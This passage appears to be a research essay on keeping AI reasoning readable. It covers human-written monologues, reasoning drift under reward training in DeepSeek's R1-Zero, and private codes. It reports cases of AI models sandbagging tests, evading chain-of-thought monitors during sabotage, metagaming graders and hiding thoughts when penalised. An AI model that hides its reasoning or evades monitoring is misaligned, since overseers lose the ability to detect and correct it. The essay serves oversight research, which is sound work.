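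None of these is a rate for writing monologues. Mercor's experts mostly write problems that a model gets wrong and then correct its answers. Semafor describes more similar work at Turing, a staffing company that has worked for OpenAI, where experts write exchanges "like inner monologues of questions and answers". A chemist, for example, asks about a molecule, writes the answer, asks another question, and continues for about ten rounds. These finished questions and answers record a line of inquiry but leave out the guesses and abandoned ideas that MIRI and Dukakis wanted.

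The developer would also have to pay for checks that people wrote the monologues themselves. Mercor told Mint that it had caught some contractors using AI to do their reviews, even though it requires them to install time-tracking software. Someone who has to write a monologue every three minutes would be tempted to do the same, and the developer would then be paying human rates for a chatbot's imitation of human thinking.

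Recruiting writers may be easier now than it was for MIRI, which at first received few acceptable steps despite offering about $60 an hour. Commenters at the time recommended using data companies such as Surge AI and Scale AI instead. Mercor now has more than 100,000 professionals in its network, but its chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply.

### Generating monologues in use

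English text averages roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so a 50-word monologue is about 65 tokens long. If the system writes one before a share s of the tokens that users see, then

tokens generated per visible token = 1 + 65s

With a monologue before every token, the model generates 66 tokens for each visible one. Dukakis proposed one monologue per word instead, which reduces this to 51. The table applies these figures to an answer of 300 words, or 390 tokens, from a system that generates 50 tokens a second.

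| Monologue before | Tokens per visible token | Tokens for the answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 1 | 390 | 8 seconds |
| Every 100th token | 1.65 | 644 | 13 seconds |
| Every 20th token | 4.25 | 1,658 | 33 seconds |
| Every token | 66 | 25,740 | 8.6 minutes |

Users of reasoning models already accept delays of this size. The QwQ solutions that Du and colleagues used for training averaged 3,444 tokens, more than twice as many as the answer with a monologue before every 20th token. A monologue for every word is therefore impractical in most applications, but it is practical to write them only for the trickier words that Dukakis had in mind. MIRI's format is also practical, with about six words written for each word of the passage the player reads.

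Counting only generated tokens understates the computation. The monologue model has to read the visible text and the output model has to read the monologue, so every token passes through both networks. If the two models are the same size, a monologue before every 20th token requires 8.5 passes per visible token instead of 4.25. The delay grows less than this, because a network can process many existing tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time.

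The monologues also take time to read. With one before every 20th token, a 300-word answer comes with nearly 1,000 words of thoughts, which take a person about four minutes. With one before every word, it comes with 15,000 words, which take an hour. People could use the mouse-over window to check single words, but examining all of a system's reasoning would require an automated monitor, which would use more computing.

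### How many examples are enough

A few dozen examples can change how a model works through a problem, so MIRI's guess of 30 million words now looks high if that is the only aim. Du and colleagues cite another experiment in which a model trained on 1,000 questions with written reasoning beat o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. At MIRI's rates, Du and colleagues' own 50 human-written solutions would have cost about $4,000 to $8,000, though solving an olympiad problem surely takes longer than writing the same number of words of fiction.

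But such small sets mainly get a model to use abilities it already has. When Du and colleagues trained a model on QwQ's solutions, the variety of problems hardly mattered. The model scored 21.2% after training on five solutions to each of ten problems, and 19.3% after training on one solution to each of fifty. If it had been learning mathematics from the examples, the forty extra problems should have helped.

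This is better news for someone who wants higher scores than for someone who wants human-like reasoning. After training on fifty monologues, a model could probably reproduce the writers' tone, usual length and habit of saying "hmm". Asked to continue a court judgment, it might write that the judge has just quoted the contract, so "breach" seems likely. But no writer would have shown it how a person reads a judgment. The thought would come from what the model had learned earlier, and a reader couldn't tell it from a thought shaped by the writers' examples.

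Developers could find out how much data they need by testing the monologue model on held-out monologues about kinds of text that are missing from the training set. If the model's loss on these keeps falling as the training set grows, the model is learning something about how people think that carries over to new material. If the loss stops falling after a few thousand examples, paying for more monologues of the same sort wastes money.

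It makes sense to start with little data. A commenter on MIRI's announcement reported that the benefits of fine-tuning typically grow with something like the logarithm of the amount of data. If so, going from 1,000 monologues to 10,000 would help about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. At $1.67 per monologue, the first increase would cost about $15,000 and the second about $1.5 million.

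### Cheaper substitutes

The cheapest option is to ask an ordinary model to write as if it were a person thinking. Du and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reason aloud in a conversational tone, doubt itself and leave its mistakes in. They generated 1,024 solutions to each of their 50 problems and kept the 2,499 that were of suitable length and reached the right answer. A base model trained on these scored 12.3%, more than twice its score after training on the volunteers' solutions, but about the same as the larger model that was not trained to reason at length. Adding QwQ's solutions to the prompt as examples nearly doubled the number of usable solutions but did not improve the result. Having the model go back over its text and insert self-checks or a failed attempt did not help either. The researchers concluded that the added reflection was superficial.

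Model-generated monologues may be easy to read, but they don't record any person's thinking. A developer could keep some connection to real people by paying for a small set of human monologues and training a model to write more like them. Ten thousand human monologues would cost $17,000 to $33,000. A million generated ones, totaling 65 million tokens, would cost $650 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Annotating one in 20 of the 1.7 trillion words would cost about $54 million with generated monologues, compared with $140 billion with human-written ones.

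The generated monologues would contain no new evidence about how people think. If a writer noticed that a witness had contradicted herself in only one of the original 10,000 monologues, the model would have seen that kind of thought once and might never produce it. The developer would have a lot of text in the writers' style, but only 10,000 cases in which a person had tried to predict a word.

People could check the generated monologues instead of writing them. Reading 50 words takes about 12 seconds, so this costs roughly 10 cents at the lower rate, plus the time to read the passage. Reviewers could remove monologues that are confusing or contain false sums, but they could not tell whether a plausible thought is one a person would really have had.

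A program could select monologues even more cheaply by keeping those that help the output model predict the next word. This would remove many useless monologues, but training the monologue model on the rest would teach it to favour wording that helps the output model, which training the two models separately is meant to prevent.

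## Keeping the monologue readable under further training

A developer who has trained a readable system on human monologues will usually want to improve it, and since o1 the standard way to improve reasoning has been to reward correct results. The fifth premise is that the monologues would stay readable through this training and the system would keep using them.

### How a reward for results changes the wording

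DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published an unusually detailed account of this kind of training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a model called R1-Zero, which they trained with rewards alone, without first showing it examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each consisting of some reasoning and an answer. A program gave an attempt 1 point if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, plus a reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. It then compared each attempt with the others:

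advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and 4 are correct. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if a correct solution in English contains one Chinese word, training makes that word more probable in that place, along with the arithmetic around it. Over many questions, a habit that has no effect on the results appears in both right and wrong attempts, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel out. But a habit that helps even slightly becomes more common, whether or not a reader can follow it.

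Suppose the invented string "mar 8 vv 13 13" leads to the right answer to the marble problem 99% of the time, compared with 95% for a sum in English. In an idealised version of this training, each update multiplies the odds of the model writing the code rather than English by e^(0.99 − 0.95), or about 1.04. A model that starts out writing the code 1% of the time would write it half the time after about 115 updates (ln 99 / 0.04), a small fraction of the 10,400 in R1-Zero's training.

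But training can reinforce a private code only after the model has written it. R1-Zero wrote 512 attempts per update, or about 5.3 million in all, so a wording with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt would have come up only about five times. Reasoning is therefore more likely to drift through habits the model already has, such as switching languages or dropping words, than through a new code.

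The training also included a small penalty for departing from a reference model, which the researchers replaced with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the drift in wording, but it didn't tie the text to the way people write.

*On Thinkish* compares this with the history of English. Most English speakers today can't understand a sentence that King Alfred's translators wrote in 891, but the change took a thousand years because listeners in every generation had to understand speakers. R1-Zero's reward didn't depend on any listener understanding it. In a joined system trained on results, the output model would be a kind of listener, but it would learn the new usage at the same time.

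### What DeepSeek did about it

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues think the mixing may come from the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" also became five to seven times as frequent, but a reader can easily see what they are for.

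To make R1, a more readable model, the researchers collected several thousand questions and had R1-Zero answer each one several times. They kept solutions that were correct and reasonably well formatted. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest in the same style, and people checked the results. The researchers then trained the base model on these examples before any reinforcement learning.

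People therefore helped shape R1's reasoning style by editing a model's solutions, not by recording their own thinking as writers would in either monologue proposal. The editing had a mainly commercial purpose, since users found first-person reasoning more engaging. R1's output contains "I" more often than R1-Zero's did, and Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust R1 too much.

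A readable start didn't prevent drift once the rewards began. DeepSeek therefore added another reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

When a smaller model with seven billion weights was trained without this reward, its reasoning mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, its reasoning stayed in one language, while its mathematics scores changed little and its programming scores fell slightly. This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can erode one aspect of readability and that developers can preserve it with little loss in performance.

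The language reward covers only one aspect of readability. For example, the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from o3's reasoning would receive the full reward because every word in it is English.

The next table shows scores at four stages. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME | CNMO | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
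|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| R1 after learning from the readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| R1 after its first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The finished R1 did better than R1-Zero on AIME and programming but worse on CNMO and GPQA. These differences don't isolate the effect of readability on performance, because the two models' training also differed in many other ways. Guo and colleagues attribute the low mathematics scores in the second row to the small number of examples.

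### Strange words and missing thoughts

The vocabulary of o3 is the best-known case of drift in a later model. According to *On Thinkish*, o3 used "watchers" for human overseers, "fudge" for sabotage and "cunning" for getting around constraints. A reader who knows these meanings can understand some of the text, but other words, such as "overshadows", seem to change meaning with context.

The drift hasn't continued in one direction. The same essay describes GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as progressively more legible than o3, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI corrected the problem. It describes the reasoning of Anthropic's and Google's models as largely plain English. Emmons and colleagues also found the reasoning of the five models they graded almost completely legible. Rewarding results makes drift possible, but how far it goes evidently depends on the rest of the training.

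OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack quotes the finding that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths", so the decline doesn't seem to be simply because Astra writes less.

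The text may still be legible. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning within ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and thinks that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But a monitor may understand every sentence and still miss what the model left out. The results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do more than what it usually does.

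The overview does not identify reinforcement learning as the cause either. Astra's looped layers or its greater general ability could also have contributed. An earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, followed two large training runs directly. According to *On Thinkish*, the study found that training did not materially reduce monitorability on average, but on some tasks the reasoning became shorter and harder to monitor. A reader who had reviewed the study objected in the comments that its tests used blatant misbehaviour, such as cheating on a programming task, and could miss a decline in subtler cases.

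Astra suggests that keeping a monologue's wording human would solve only part of the problem. The language reward, or a stricter version of it, could keep the monologue in good English while further training changed which thoughts appeared in it.

### Never rewarding the monologue model

The next-word proposal avoids all of this pressure on the monologue model by training it only to imitate the writers.

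The essay *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* favours a similar restriction for AI in general. Its author had hoped companies would stick to "pure language modeling" and worries about reinforcement learning that makes the underlying models more capable. The author accepts fine-tuning that makes a model more helpful without dramatically improving its abilities, as well as larger systems that call a language model many times. Dukakis's joined system, including the final fine-tuning on conversations with experts, would fit these limits.

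Keeping the monologue readable would mean giving up most of the gains from reinforcement learning. R1's accuracy on AIME, for example, rose by 15 percentage points in its first round of reinforcement learning, after it had already learned from readable examples. A monologue model would also start from human text, and models seem to learn less from that than from other models' solutions.

A developer could try to recover some of the loss by rewarding only the output model. The monologues would stay as readable as before, but the rewards would encourage the output model to ignore them whenever it did better without them.

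Rewarding only the output model could also give it motives that the monologue doesn't show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how someone will grade or monitor it. People who guess the next word of a newspaper article don't think about graders, so a monologue model would rarely write such thoughts. An output model trained on rewards might still choose its words to please a grader, and the monologue wouldn't show it.

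### Penalising improbable text

Dukakis's other suggestion, which he made before the next-word proposal, allows rewards for results but adds a penalty for unnatural text. A base model reads the reasoning, and the developer subtracts points in proportion to how improbable the base model finds it. With λ for the strength of the penalty,

reward = points for the answer − λ · (average loss per token under the base model)

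Unlike R1-Zero's reference model, the base model stays the same throughout training, so its standard doesn't drift.

Suppose the English sum in the marble problem has an average loss of 1 per token and the code has 6. The code earns 0.04 more for correct answers but loses an extra 5λ, so any λ above 0.008 makes English the better choice. The formula's use of an average matters because, if the English sum takes 50 tokens and the code takes 5, their total losses are 50 and 30, and a penalty on the total would favour the code. For a related reason, Dukakis wanted to remove any incentive for terseness, so that the model wouldn't fit more information into fewer tokens.

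The penalty also discourages good ideas that are unusual. If an original approach to a problem has an average loss of 2 instead of 1, and λ is 0.1, it has to raise the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points to offset the extra penalty. A weaker penalty would discourage such ideas less, but a more useful code could then overcome it.

Probable text can also be bad reasoning, as the false lemmas in Chandra and colleagues' experiment showed. The penalty would keep the monologue sounding natural, but would not make it true or ensure that the output depended on it.

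Dukakis acknowledged that a model could still give ordinary words private meanings. He suggested adding noise to the reasoning, which would disrupt such meanings, and tracking how the model uses pairs of synonyms during training. If it starts using "so" and "therefore" in increasingly different places, the choice between them may have begun to carry information that readers can't see. He pointed out that this check could fail if the network represents the two words too similarly. It would also raise false alarms, since writers often prefer one synonym for stylistic reasons.

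### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Many rewards come from other language models, called graders, that score a model's work. If graders also see the reasoning, the model is rewarded for writing thoughts they score highly. Penalising a model for unwanted thoughts can teach it to hide them rather than stop having them, as Baker and colleagues found in the experiment that *On Thinkish* describes.

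For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought in reinforcement learning, but the policy has been hard to follow. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reports that a new automated system found violations in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and two smaller models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability.

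Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, examined the evidence. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis after discussing it with staff at both organisations. The episode suggests that a small amount of accidental grading needn't ruin a model's reasoning, but also that a company can break its own rule in several models before noticing.

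When Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek's R1 to be helpful, they showed the grader only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. When they trained it to be harmless, they showed the grader the reasoning too, so that it could catch harmful content there. The drawback of hiding the reasoning is that the grader can't correct a dangerous plan or a false step that happens to lead to a good answer.

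Even if developers follow the rule perfectly, training can still put pressure on the monologue in two indirect ways. First, developers read a model's reasoning, notice a problem and change the training data, so the problems that survive tend to be ones that don't show in the text. A commenter on *On Thinkish* replied that this pressure is far weaker than a direct reward, but that nobody knows by how much.

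The other route is through the network itself, because training the answer also changes the reasoning if the same weights produce both. A model that learns never to give dangerous information in its answers may also learn not to discuss it in its visible reasoning. *On Thinkish* presents this as a fact but cites no experiment. Gurnee and colleagues observed a comparable effect when they trained a model on what it would say if interrupted, which also changed its behaviour when nobody interrupted it. Their result makes leakage plausible but doesn't show how much it affects chains of thought. MIRI's two modes would be vulnerable to this leakage.

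### Separate models for thinking and answering

Using two networks would keep training on the answers from changing the monologue through shared weights. One model writes the monologue, and another reads it and writes the answer that users see. Users and graders judge only the answers, so the pressure to sound polite or confident falls on the answering model. The thinking model can consider an unpleasant option in plain words without being penalized.

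The division looks like Dukakis's, but it doesn't specify how the thinking model learns. Rewarding it for correct answers avoids teaching it to look good, but doesn't teach it to be readable either, so the two networks could still develop the code from the marble problem together. *On Thinkish* concedes that some indirect pressure remains. For example, if users dislike frank answers, a thinking model rewarded for satisfied users will gain by avoiding the thoughts that lead to such answers.

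A developer could limit this by training the answering model on human monologues and then keeping it fixed while training the thinking model with rewards. The thinking model would gain only from text that the answering model already responds to, so an unfamiliar code should be less useful. The thinking model might still find strange phrases that push the answering model towards the right word. *On Thinkish* mentions a related check in which a weaker model tests whether it can follow each step. Both methods limit the thinking model to what its reader can use, which may keep it from using ideas that a stronger reader would understand.

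Separate networks also cost more to train and run, and the answering model can bypass the reasoning if it sees the question. According to *On Thinkish*, none of the remedies that make thoughts harder to hide are robust. Separation by itself removes only one reason for hiding thoughts and doesn't make them harder to hide.

### The case for letting readability go

DeepSeek's researchers left R1-Zero's reasoning alone because they believed a model that copies human reasoning can't do better than its examples, and that human solutions often omit the reflection and checking a model needs. Training with rewards alone, they argued, lets a model find approaches that no person would have written down. On this view, unreadable passages may be part of what makes a model better than the human examples, and forcing it back into human language is a waste. R1-Zero's higher scores on CNMO and GPQA fit this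 argument, but R1's results on AIME and programming show that a more readable model can be just as strong.

Efficiency is another argument. Kahn reports studies in which looped networks matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. *On Thinkish* uses the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep reasoning readable. It described the tax as small while companies had no efficient way to make models reason without text, but predicted that the tax would become hard to bear if they found one, since most customers don't know to ask for readable reasoning.

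Unreadable reasoning might have an advantage for safety. A developer can't directly trace how a small change in a chain of thought would affect the answer, because the model picks each token at random from its probabilities. If the model reasons in activations instead, the whole calculation is continuous, and the developer can train it on examples of good answers, without a grader that the model could learn to deceive. But most developers would still want to reward such a model for completing tasks, and they would no longer have the text that might show how it completes them.

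A simpler objection is that a model's behaviour matters more than its thoughts. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks at OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI treats good behaviour as its main protection and monitoring as an additional one. But it cautioned in a later clarification to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested. Reading the reasoning is one way to find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

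Many critics of Astra's design worried more about what would follow Astra than about Astra itself. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others feared that competitors would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning, with both technical specifications and political support.

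Such a standard would spread the burden of keeping reasoning readable across competitors, which no single company can do. It would probably not lead them to adopt human monologues, because a company could meet it by starting from readable reasoning, adding a language reward and setting a rule for graders, while still training the model's reasoning on results.
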